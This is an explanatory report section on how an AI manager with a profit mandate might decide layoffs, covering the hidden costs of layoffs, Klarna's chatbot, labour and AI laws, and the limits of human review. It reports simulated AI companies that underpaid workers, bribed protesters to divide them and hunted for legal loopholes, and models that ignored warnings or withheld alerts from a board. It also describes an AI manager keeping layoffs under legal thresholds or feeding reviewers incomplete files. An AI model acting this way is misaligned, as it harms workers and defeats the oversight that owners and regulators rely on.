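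Managers' jobs would be more at risk in an AI-run firm than in one that uses AI. A human chief executive cannot read every report from a company of 10,000 people and depends on layers of managers to pass on what matters. An AI system could, so it would need fewer managers whose main work is relaying information. It would still need people to deal with staff in person, as Andon Labs did with the employee who kept arriving late.

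## What layoffs cost a firm through staff, customers and reputation

Companies adopting AI have so far shrunk mostly by hiring less. Layoffs cost a firm more than severance pay, and part of the cost comes later, through the people who stay and the customers they serve. A full profit calculation would include all these costs. Researchers have measured some of them fairly well, but few appear in a firm's ordinary accounts, which may be most of what an AI manager has to go on.

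### How the remaining staff respond

Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, tested how a layoff affects the people who keep their jobs. They set up a call centre in Germany and hired 195 people to work two shifts, a week apart, on a telephone survey. In one group, they laid off a random fifth of the workers between the shifts and told the rest that this was to save money. The remaining workers had no reason to worry about themselves, because they were paid at the start of the shift and had known from the outset that there would be no further work. They still got 12% less done than workers in the comparison groups, and the quality of their work fell too.

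In one comparison group, the researchers also removed a fifth of the staff but told the remaining workers only that fewer people would be there. Output per worker did not change, so the damage came from the news of the layoff rather than the smaller team.

If a firm of 100 lays off 20 people and the other 80 do 12% less work, it also loses the equivalent of nearly ten more people's work. Even if software does all the work of the 20, that loss offsets almost half of the wage savings for as long as the drop lasts.

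The experiment cannot show how long that is, because it covered only one shift of three and a half hours. The workers also thought the layoff was unfair, as people are likely to when staff are chosen at random to cut costs. Workers might be more understanding of a firm that lays people off after losing its biggest customer. In a permanent job, fear of being laid off next could make people work harder or look for another job. Heinz and colleagues deliberately ruled out both effects.

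Other research suggests that many remaining staff do look elsewhere. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, studied quitting at some 200 companies. Those that laid off 0.5% of their staff had a turnover rate of 13%, 2.6 percentage points above the average, according to Managerial Econ's *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* gives the result as a 31% rise in voluntary departures the year after a firm cuts 1% of its workforce. At a firm of 1,000 where 104 people would normally leave, that is 32 extra departures after ten layoffs.

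The way a worker leaves affects whether colleagues quit. Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson (2023), in *Who Is Leaving and Why?*, followed nearly a million workers at 1,620 stores of an American retail chain. Quits were ten times more likely after company-wide layoffs than after voluntary departures, according to Christian (2023), *'I'm next, I need to save myself'*. Voluntary departures also led good workers to quit, though in smaller numbers and more slowly, because they took the departures as a sign of better jobs elsewhere. Dismissals had little effect and sometimes reduced quitting, since colleagues were often glad to see the person go (UBC Magazine, *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*).

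These differences give an AI manager a further reason to shrink the firm through attrition or stricter performance targets rather than layoffs. But when the chain dismissed a strong performer without a clear reason, other strong performers began to leave too. Staff would probably see through stricter targets once the firm used them to dismiss people they knew to be good.

### Small layoffs and deep ones

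The most complete attempt to measure these reactions comes from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow* (Martin, 2025) compares reviews before and after 304 large layoffs at 197 companies between 2021 and 2025. Ratings from current employees fell by 0.16 stars out of five in the first six months. They began to recover only in the second year, and at that pace would take 32 months to return to their earlier level. Ratings fell most among better-paid employees, whom Martin takes to be the ones a firm most wants to keep.

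Martin estimates that the effects of layoffs on the remaining staff cost a firm about 5% of its remaining payroll in the first year. Most of this comes from extra quits, and the rest from the lower output of disengaged staff. Martin assumes that layoffs raise the normal quit rate of 13.5% a year by 40%, to about 19%, and that replacing each person who quits costs 75% of a salary.

The weakest step is the 40%, which is the rise in the number of current employees who applied for jobs through Glassdoor after writing a review. The number rose because many more people wrote reviews after the layoff, and some of them might have been looking for work anyway. Individual reviewers were no more likely to apply than before. Still, the figure is close to Trevor and Nyberg's 31%.

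The table assumes that a firm employs 1,000 people at $60,000 each, that a layoff of any size costs it 5.2% of the remaining payroll, and that it can manage without the people it lays off. The table leaves out severance.

| People laid off | Wages saved in a year | Cost through remaining staff | Net gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.2 million | $3.1 million | −$1.9 million |
| 50 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | about 0 |
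| 100 | $6.0 million | $2.8 million | +$3.2 million |
| 200 | $12.0 million | $2.5 million | +$9.5 million |

With severance of $30,000 each, the firm breaks even in the first year at about 94 layoffs instead of 50.

The cost surely rises with the size of the layoff, though we can't tell from Martin's average by how much. If the call-centre result held for a whole year, laying off 200 people would cost $5.8 million in lost output alone, more than double the figure in the table, but the layoff would still be profitable. These costs are therefore a strong argument against laying off 2% of staff, since a firm can make a cut that small through attrition in a couple of months, but a much weaker argument against a deep cut if AI can do the work.

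The effect on staff is also a reason not to cut jobs often. Ratings from current staff fell about twice as far in the first months after a repeat layoff as after the first one. A human board might revisit headcount once a year, but software can recalculate the best number every week. An AI manager that cut jobs whenever that number fell would do this damage again each time.

Layoffs blamed on AI also harm a firm that still needs people to work with the AI. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that employees' opinion of AI dropped sharply when companies announced such layoffs, and concluded that many employees resist AI because they have watched colleagues lose jobs to it. Someone has to check the AI's output and correct its mistakes, and staff who expect it to replace them have little reason to help it improve.

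### Lost knowledge and later hiring

The knowledge that laid-off workers take with them seems to be worth something, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. Bai, Li and Ma, in *Thy Bust, My Boom*, found that smaller and younger firms grew when nearby technology companies laid off staff after the dot-com bubble burst. Only firms that hired the highly skilled workers and invested in technology to match made lasting gains in revenue and productivity. The technology companies saved on wages, but some of their know-how went to other firms.

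A damaged reputation can also make later hiring more expensive. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019) used corporate scandals to measure this. After a scandal, job seekers were less likely to click on the firm's job postings, and the firm raised wages, especially for people with advanced degrees. A layoff damages a firm's reputation less than a scandal does, so the effect is probably smaller. If the firm of 1,000 had to offer 2% more to 135 recruits a year, the extra pay would come to $162,000 in the first year. That is much less than the cost of the quits, but it would grow as each year's recruits joined at the higher rate.

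### Do firms that lay people off do worse?

If these costs are large, they should show up in profits. Steel and House (2024), in *Short-term pain for long-term gain?*, combined 905 results from earlier research on downsizing and financial performance. The results varied widely, but many were negative and there was little sign of a long-term gain. The CU Denver Business School (2020) describes a study of American listed companies from 1980 to 2016, which found that those quick to lay off staff did worse afterwards. *Dumb and Dumber*, on US manufacturers, found that profitability fell after downsizing, and fell more in industries that spend heavily on research, as one would expect if the lost knowledge matters.

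None of this proves that the layoffs caused the harm, because troubled firms are the ones that lay people off. HR Magazine reports that poor performers tend to cut staff before they sell assets. *Separations Revisited* (Dobbin, Fernandez and Zohar, 2026) offers an explanation. Highly productive firms pay workers well below what they bring in, so they still make money on each job when business worsens. Less productive firms lack that margin and cannot easily cut pay, so they cut jobs. Comparing firms that laid people off with firms that didn't therefore partly means comparing weak firms with strong ones.

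*Dumb and Dumber* adjusts for each firm's earlier performance, which helps. But managers often know about a lost contract months before it appears in the accounts, and researchers can't adjust for trouble that only managers know about. The call-centre experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the layoffs at random, but it measured effort rather than profit.

The reason for a cut seems to matter as well. *Examining the Incidence of Downsizing and Its Effect on Establishment Performance* (Cappelli, 2000) found that downsizing reduced labour costs per employee but also sales per employee. Cuts at workplaces with excess capacity did somewhat better on sales. This result would support an AI manager that laid people off because there was too little work for them, but a manager that did so while the order book was full would be taking the risk that software could not replace them.

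### What customers object to and what they buy

Customers may object to the layoffs themselves or to worse service afterwards. Their reaction to the layoffs depends partly on the reason the company gives. In *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*, Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues found that consumers react worse when a firm moves jobs abroad than when it automates them, because they see offshoring as a worse breach of the firm's obligations to society. AI may therefore be one of the less damaging reasons to give, which would help to explain AI washing.

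There is less evidence on whether disapproval changes what people buy, and some of it comes from questions about AI in general. A 2026 survey asked 500 consumers how an advertisement made with AI would affect their likelihood of buying. Pirc (2026), in *Why AI-Created Advertising Can Hurt Purchase Likelihood*, reports that 44% said it would make no difference, but that there were too many negative answers to ignore. People may not act on such answers when they buy.

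An experimental market in *Creative destruction* (2026) came closer to a real purchase. Consumers stated how much they would pay for games designed either by AI or by amateurs. Those who didn't know which was which would pay more for the AI's games. Those who knew would also pay more, but their premium was about a third smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. People may dislike the idea of AI taking over creative work and still want the better game. But no consumer in the experiment was thinking of an actual person who had lost a job, and a game is not a service that customers need when something has gone wrong.

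### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, ran the best-known test of customer service without people. In February 2024 it said that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. By Klarna's figures, conversations took two minutes instead of eleven and repeat inquiries fell by 25% (Fortune (2024)). That August its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, spoke of reducing the workforce to about 2,000 but gave no deadline (Fortune (2024)).

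Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the cost-cutting had gone too far. In the interview, carried by The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". The trade site CX Dive reported that customers had been complaining about impersonal service and difficulty reaching a person. Klarna promised that customers would always be able to speak to a human and began recruiting.

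Neither Klarna's cut nor its reversal had much to do with its own headcount, although many accounts present it as a company that replaced its staff with AI and had to take them back. The chatbot had mostly taken work from agents employed by outside contractors. The recruitment began as a pilot with two agents, who worked remotely and logged in when they chose. Klarna wanted people like them to replace the few thousand agents its contractors employed. Within two weeks Siemiatkowski had clarified that the company was not retreating from AI (March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*).

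Klarna's own workforce shrank for other reasons and over a longer period. The figures below come from Fortune and Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)*, with the latest from Tech Jacks Solutions.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| 2022 | more than 7,000 |
| February 2024 | 4,200 |
| December 2024 | 3,422 |
| September 2025 | 2,907 |
| May 2026 | about 3,000 |

Most of the fall came before the chatbot's launch, at a time when investors had cut the company's valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion. Since then, headcount has fallen about as fast as it would if a fifth of the staff left each year and the company replaced few of them. In the May 2025 interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected attrition to reduce the workforce to about 2,500 within a year. It stayed at roughly 3,000, so the decline seems to have paused.

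Klarna's CEO still expects the company to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs (Munis, 2026, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). With a fifth of its staff leaving each year, Klarna could reach that size while replacing about half of those who leave.

Klarna also paid to keep the support of its remaining staff. In late 2024 Siemiatkowski promised to pass some of the savings from AI on to them through faster raises (Fortune (2024)), and a year later the company said that average pay had risen by nearly 60% since 2022 (Customer Service Manager's *Klarna Credits AI for Halving Workforce*). Some of that rise may reflect lower-paid people leaving, but the promise gave employees a reason to make the AI work, which layoffs tend to destroy.

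The complaints have not visibly hurt Klarna's sales. Klarna (2026) reported 120 million active customers in the second quarter of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, and a 27% rise in revenue. In the third quarter, purchases through Klarna rose by 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). Sales might have grown faster with better service, but outsiders cannot check this. Shoppers also choose Klarna for the credit, and most probably never contact support.

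Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $51 million to $58 million over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but fell from about 6.2% to 5.6% of revenue. The chatbot's workload had grown to the equivalent of 853 agents by November 2025, and Siemiatkowski put its savings at $60 million (Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025)). Klarna's correction was thus to add some human service to a system that still runs mainly on AI.

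### When criticism changes a decision

The possible reprieves at Xsolla and the US government's rehiring of workers it had fired by mistake were partial reversals too. Both employers reconsidered particular workers but kept their plans to shrink. Klarna changed more, but because of bad service rather than the job losses.

Fear of criticism may affect companies' announcements more than their decisions to cut jobs. Siemiatkowski has accused other technology executives of playing down AI's effect on jobs because they fear a backlash. That fear may partly explain why employers had attributed so few layoffs to AI by October 2026.

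Layoffs do the least damage to a firm's reputation among its staff when that reputation is already poor. In Martin's data, current employees' ratings fell by 0.22 stars after layoffs at the best-rated third of companies and did not recover within two years. At the worst-rated third they fell by only 0.02, which could be chance. An AI manager that learned from such figures would have less reason to avoid layoffs at a firm where previous managers had treated staff badly than at one where they had treated them well.

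Criticism probably also matters less where customers have little contact with staff or cannot easily switch. Siemiatkowski, for example, thinks AI could never replace the Klarna employees who deal with large retailers such as Nike, because that business depends on a personal relationship. Losing one such client would cost Klarna far more than losing a shopper who gives up on a chatbot, and the reason for the loss would be clearer.

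### Whether an AI manager would count these costs

An AI manager could estimate most of these costs if it had the right records and enough time to see them build up.

| Cost | When it starts to show | Where a system could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower output | Within days | Call logs, sales per hour |
| Extra quits | Within weeks, and for a year or more | Resignations, recruitment spending |
| Dearer recruitment | When the firm next hires | Applicants per job, starting pay |
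| Lost customers | Over months | Cancellations, mixed with other causes |
| Lost knowledge | When somebody needs it | Nowhere directly |

If people quit six months after a layoff, the firm would record the cost of replacing them under recruitment, with no link to the layoff, so a system with a quarterly target would probably miss it.

Human executives make the same mistake. Klarna's early measures of its chatbot all looked good, so a system judged on them would have had no reason to stop cutting staff. Repeat inquiries, for example, can fall because customers got their answer or because they gave up.

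People with experience of layoffs have a sense of the costs. Heinz and colleagues described their call centre to 43 personnel managers at German companies and asked them to predict how the remaining workers would respond. On average, the predictions were remarkably accurate. A language model has probably absorbed a good deal of this knowledge from published research. It is less certain that the model would use it when told to maximise profit, since that instruction made models more willing to dismiss ambiguous warnings in So's experiment. An owner could avoid relying on the model's judgement by adding an estimated cost to each proposed layoff from the start, such as Martin's 5% of payroll, and replacing the estimate with the firm's own figures as they came in.

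These costs may also be smaller when the manager is an AI. In the Minecraft test reported in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, the AI manager cut pay by 40%, and workers stayed motivated because they reacted less emotionally to a machine's judgement. The call-centre workers slowed down because they thought their employer had treated colleagues unfairly. If people are slower to see unfairness in a machine's decision, they may punish it less, and layoffs would then cost a firm less under an AI manager than under a human one.

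The AI manager in that test cut pay, not jobs, so the reaction to a real layoff could be quite different. Staff might also blame the owners who put the system in charge. But an AI manager would have records of how its staff responded, and if they hardly responded, a profit mandate would favour deeper cuts.

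## What the law lets an AI manager decide

Staff may forgive a machine more easily than a person, but a firm owes them the same notice pay and severance whichever one planned the layoffs. Some newer laws add duties when a firm uses software in the decision. Most of these rules govern how a firm ends jobs and whose jobs it ends, and very few limit how many it can end.

### Who answers for an AI manager

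An AI system cannot be a company director in the main jurisdictions. The Delaware General Corporation Law, which covers most of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. German law has the same rule for the management board of a stock corporation, and Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. Software also cannot be an employer, because an employer must be able to sign contracts, owe wages and appear in court. This is why Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the shop's staff.

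The company is therefore responsible for what its software does. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a firm that blamed its software for an unlawful dismissal would probably lose too.

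Directors also remain responsible. Under the British act they must use independent judgement and reasonable care, and have regard to employees' interests when they pursue the company's success. A director who let a system with a profit mandate set headcount and never checked the results could be in breach. But directors owe these duties to the company, so laid-off workers cannot normally sue over them. Directors therefore have much more reason to check that the cuts are good for the company than that they are fair.

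### Notice and justification

In the United States, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. A layoff counts as large if at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the site's workers. Employers must also give notice if they close a whole unit and at least 50 people lose their jobs.

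A 1998 directive on collective redundancies sets the minimum rules in the European Union. The employer must consult workers' representatives, aiming to reach an agreement, and notify a public authority. The layoffs can take effect no sooner than 30 days after that notification. The table applies the rules to a firm that lays off 200 of the 1,000 people at one site in a single month.

| Place | Does the rule apply? | What the firm must do |
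|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Only if a whole unit closes | 60 days' notice |
| New York | Only if a whole unit closes | 90 days' notice |
| California | Yes | 60 days' notice |
| EU minimum | Yes | Consult, notify the authority, wait 30 days |
| Germany | Yes | All of the EU steps, justify each dismissal, negotiate compensation |

At $60,000 a year, 60 days' pay is about $9,900 per person, or $2.0 million for 200 people, while laying them off saves $12 million a year. A firm that skips the notice still owes the workers up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so it gains nothing by breaking the law and loses the work they would have done during the notice period. In the earlier example of the idle worker, two months of notice pay would mean that a layoff saves money only if the slack lasts more than eleven months, up from nine.

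An employer may be able to stay under the thresholds by spreading a cut over a year. US law adds up layoffs over 90 days unless the employer can show that they had separate causes, so monthly batches still count as one cut. An AI manager could easily plan around such a limit, although repeated layoffs do more damage to the remaining staff than a single round.

German law protects workers from dismissal well beyond the EU minimum. In firms with more than ten employees, an employer can dismiss someone with over six months' service only for their conduct, a personal reason such as long illness, or urgent business needs. For business-need dismissals, the employer must choose among comparable workers by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, with an exception for people whose skills the firm particularly needs. Software that ranked staff by work rate would not be using the criteria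 the law requires.

The employer must also consult the works council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. For a cut of this size, the council can also insist on a compensation plan. But German courts check only that the decision to cut 200 posts was not arbitrary, not whether it was good business. An AI manager could therefore choose the number of posts to cut more or less freely, while the law would control who was dismissed and what the dismissals cost the firm.

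In China, some arbitrators and courts have questioned an employer's reason for cutting a job. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a model arbitration case about a worker surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand until the employer automated the work with AI. The employer dismissed Liu under a clause that permits dismissal when the circumstances behind a contract change fundamentally. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and did not count as such a change. A Hangzhou court also ruled for a worker who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over the worker's previous job.

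These rulings make it more expensive to replace a worker but do not forbid it. Chinese severance is normally a month's pay per year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. For a worker with ten years' service on $5,000 a month, that means $100,000 instead of $50,000. The same law also allows mass layoffs because of major technological change if the employer has first tried to change the workers' contracts.

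### What protection does to the number of jobs

Laws that make dismissal expensive also deter hiring, because an employer may later have to pay to let a new worker go. In theory, these laws could reduce hiring by more or less than they reduce firing. In *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (1990), a model of European firms by Samuel Bentolila and Giuseppe Bertola, dismissal costs reduced firing more than hiring, and average employment rose slightly.

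Studies of reforms that made firing harder find that firms fire and hire less, with small effects on total employment. In 1990 Italy raised the cost of unfair dismissal for firms with fewer than about 15 employees, but not for larger ones. Adriana Kugler and Giovanni Pica (2008) compared the two groups in *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows* and found that small firms then hired and lost fewer permanent workers. In the United States, *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), by David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab, found that employment fell by 0.8% to 1.7% in states where courts let workers sue over broken implied promises of job security.

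An American study by Autor, William Kerr and Kugler (2007) found that factories used more capital per worker after protections against dismissal were introduced. An AI manager would have a similar reason to prefer software. Suppose a firm has a one-in-five chance of having to end a new job at a cost of $45,000. Hiring someone on $60,000 then costs $69,000 on average in the first year, so software that does the same work for $65,000 is cheaper.

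All these studies predate software that can do office work, so the shift towards machines could be larger now. Firms in Fofanah's simulation filled openings with AI workers.

### European limits on decisions by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a job. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The fine for a breach can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

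The difficult question is how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Uber lost on this point in Amsterdam. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice was similarly strict about credit scores, ruling that the score itself can be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, software that ranks employees for layoff could count as making the decision even if a manager signs the letters. That case concerned a loan, and courts have yet to settle the point for layoffs.

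The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter but covers only people who work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. About 43 million people in the EU do such work (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Under the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers also have a right to information about the automated systems and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). They have a right to human review of any significant decision, even if it does not end the contract.

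 The right to human review applies to any significant decision, including ones that fall short of ending the contract.

The directive binds governments, which had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before, and the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds Lithuania. In the other 23 countries, drivers cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company yet, but the GDPR still protects them.

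Germany was still drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platforms, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). A German warehouse picker managed by the same kind of software would therefore have to rely on ordinary employment law and the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act will cover employers more widely. It classes AI systems for recruitment, promotion, task allocation, performance monitoring and contract termination as high-risk. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems and tell workers before using them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The act will not limit how many people a firm lays off, and it is unclear whether it would cover a system that decides only that a firm needs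 200 fewer people and leaves a manager to choose them.

### California and other American states

California's first attempt to regulate AI managers failed in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to the law firm Mintz (2025), he did so partly because he thought that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency already covered some of the same uses. SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to look at other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employment lawyers at Fisher Phillips pointed out that the bill did not require the reviewer to overturn any decision.

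Its successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 but does not apply until 1 July 2027. Unions had told Newsom that his record on AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run, and he signed seven of the nine they wanted (Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

SB 947 will stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that the worker must get a notice naming a human contact and can ask for a description of the data used. The law covers employers of any size, but a union contract can waive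 it under certain conditions.

A second law, SB 951, deals with mass layoffs. It keeps the existing 60 days' notice, thresholds and penalties (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*). From 1 January 2027, employers must also state in the notice when AI or automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. An early version, which Fisher Phillips (2026) described in February, would have required 90 days' notice when AI was the cause.

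Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has similarly asked employers whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the cuts. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had said yes. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) expresses similar doubt that Californian employers will admit it. An AI-run firm might find it harder to deny the cause, because the system that planned the cuts would probably have left a written record of its reasons.

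California's civil-rights regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including in dismissals. The California privacy agency's rules require businesses to assess the risks before using automated technology for employment decisions, and businesses may have to report the results from April 2028 (Paul Hastings). New York City's Local Law 144 mainly requires bias audits of hiring tools.

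Three of the laws that Newsom signed in September directly limit replacing workers with AI. One prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and another requires public-school employees and contractors to be people. The third requires businesses to provide a human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

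The customer-service law comes closest to setting a minimum headcount for private firms. If 100 customers an hour ask for a person and each call takes ten minutes, a firm needs about 17 agents on duty. Staffing the line for 84 hours a week takes about 36 full-time workers. An AI manager could not cut below that number however good its chatbot was, but it could hire contractors for the work or try to reduce how many customers ask for a person.

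### A ban, a delay or a price

These rules affect a profit calculation in different ways.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Human directors | In force | Ban on software holding the office |
| US layoff notice | In force | Delay, worth up to 60 days' pay (90 in New York) |
| EU collective redundancies | In force | Delay, plus the cost of consultation |
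| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Ban on fully automated dismissal, with exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | National law in four countries | Ban on software ending a contract |
| California, SB 951 | From 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, which may cost reputation |
| California, SB 947 | From 1 July 2027 | Ban on sole reliance, plus the cost of review |
| EU AI Act, employment rules | From 2 December 2027 | Cost of oversight and record-keeping |

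A system that cared only about profit would break a rule whenever complying cost more than the expected penalty. SB 947 carries a civil penalty of $500. If a proper review takes four hours at $50 an hour, it costs $200, and skipping it is cheaper whenever the chance of being penalised is below 40%. But the state's Labor Commissioner can also order reinstatement. If that came with six months' back pay, totalling $30,000, skipping the review would be cheaper only if the chance of being penalised were below about 0.7%.

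Rules that cancel a decision are much stronger than rules that only fine the firm for it. A German firm that dismisses 200 people without consulting the works council saves about a week, the time the council has to respond. If the courts take eight months to declare the dismissals void, the firm could owe $8 million in back pay and still employ all 200 people.

Owners could also forbid the system to break the law, whatever the expected gain. If it followed that instruction and recognised what the law required, it would treat illegal acts as forbidden instead of weighing the penalties against the gains.

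### A company told to maximise capital

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how a language model with a profit goal behaves as the law changes. The experiment placed one company and three workers in an isolated, simulated town. DeepSeek-Chat played the company, the workers, the judge, the legislature and a referee who worked out the consequences of each action.

The company's instructions described the AI as a "strategic AI core" whose sole mission was to maximise capital and ensure long-term profitability. They allowed the AI to break the law if the expected reward outweighed the risk. The company started with $100,000 and paid $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. The researchers ran each setting six times, and each run covered four months with two rounds of decisions a month.

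The workers' welfare score combines pay, hours, cash and the company's spending on safety. The other columns are averages per run.

| Legal setting | Workers' welfare | Protests and sabotage | Workers' lawsuits | Company's lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 58.75 | 8 | – | 0 |
| Law develops from nothing | 67.52 | 5.67 | 7 | 0.83 |
| The same, with corrupt courts | – | 5.66 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
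| Basic labour code from the start | 74.72 | 2.83 | 5.5 | 1.83 |
| The same code, but suing is expensive | 69.63 | 0.33 | 5.83 | 0 |

Without any law, the company cut wages and safety spending. When the workers protested, it offered some of them bonuses to divide the group. It tried this eight times, and in seven of those cases fewer than two workers kept protesting. Once the legislature closed one loophole, the company moved to another. In one setting it paid $29.50 an hour when the legal minimum was $30, and went back to the legal wage when the workers sued.

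The small underpayment makes sense as a gamble. Paying three workers 50 cents an hour less saves about $260 a month. One of the experiment's codes requires an employer to repay the shortfall plus a penalty of 200% of the wages owed. If that means 200% of the shortfall, losing a claim costs the employer about $780, so underpaying is profitable on average if the workers win less than a third of the time.

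Enforcement matters as much as the penalty. In the setting where suing was expensive, a worker paid $200 to file and lost pay for the time it took. Each worker's share of a month's shortfall is only about $87, so a rational worker would not sue over it. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower welfare in this setting partly to workers being deterred from suing, but workers sued about as often as before. They may instead have been worse off because suing cost them money.

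The differences in welfare are also uncertain. If the reported spread is the variation between the six runs, the gap between no law and developing law is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Corruption had a clearer effect on the company's behaviour. When the courts and legislature reversed 70% of the outcomes that favoured workers, the company sued about five times as often.

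The experiment cannot show whether the company would have made layoffs, because its instructions forbade it to fire anyone, even though they also listed "unethical layoffs" as an example of a permitted illegal action. The instructions invited the company to weigh crime against profit, which no sensible owner would do, so its willingness to break the law is weak evidence of how a system with ordinary instructions would behave. DeepSeek-Chat played every part, so the conflict between company and workers may reflect what it had read about them. The experiment does show that a model can weigh the penalty for breaking a law against the profit and look for the least expensive way around the law. An AI manager might, for example, keep a layoff one person below the size that requires advance notice.

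### Whether human review restrains a decision

Most of the new rules rely on a person checking what the software proposes. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such checks in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking required. In Poland, software once sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they got. Staff could change the result, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group. The sorting was so crude that the software is unlikely to have been right nearly every time.

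The law can require a human reviewer to do more than sign off on a decision. Under the California privacy agency's rules, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 goes further than the vetoed bill because it blocks a dismissal if the check fails.

Two summaries disagree on which evidence the reviewer must use. According to CDF Labor Law's summary, the reviewer may rely on the data behind the system's output or on other supporting information. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), the information must come from outside the system. The difference matters for people like Amazon's trainers, whose work often does not appear in the scan records.

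Properly reviewing a layoff costs little compared with the wages it saves. If Meta had spent four hours reviewing each of its 8,000 cuts, the work would have taken 32,000 hours, or about two months for 100 reviewers. At $50 an hour, that would have cost $1.6 million, about a third of 1% of the wages saved in a year even if the employees had earned only $60,000 each. A firm that skimps on review is more likely to be avoiding delay or unwelcome answers than saving money.

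The reviewer's independence is harder to secure. In an AI-run firm, the reviewer might depend on the AI manager for the case file, the deadline and perhaps their own job. The file could leave out facts that would save a worker's job. In So's experiment, a profit mandate similarly made models less likely to alert the board. SB 947 gives workers some protection against this by giving them a right to a description of their own data. In Germany, the works council also reads the case, and the AI manager cannot replace it.

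Even a good reviewer has little influence on the size of a cut. When software flags a worker for missing a target and the reviewer disagrees, the worker keeps the job. But if a firm has decided to cut 200 posts and the reviewer takes one name off the list, the next person on it usually loses their job instead. The review may still prevent discrimination and mistakes.

An AI manager can also shrink the firm by leaving posts empty, which gives a reviewer nothing to check. Notice laws, Article 22 and SB 947 apply when somebody loses a job, but not when a post goes unfilled. These rules raise the cost of layoffs relative to attrition, so a system told to obey the law and maximise profit would have one more reason to stop hiring.

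## What happens to demand when many firms cut jobs

Leaving a post empty requires no severance pay and no reviewer, but it takes a wage out of the economy just as a layoff does. Workers are also customers, so if enough firms cut jobs, they could run short of buyers. One might expect a profit-maximising system to predict this and stop cutting jobs.

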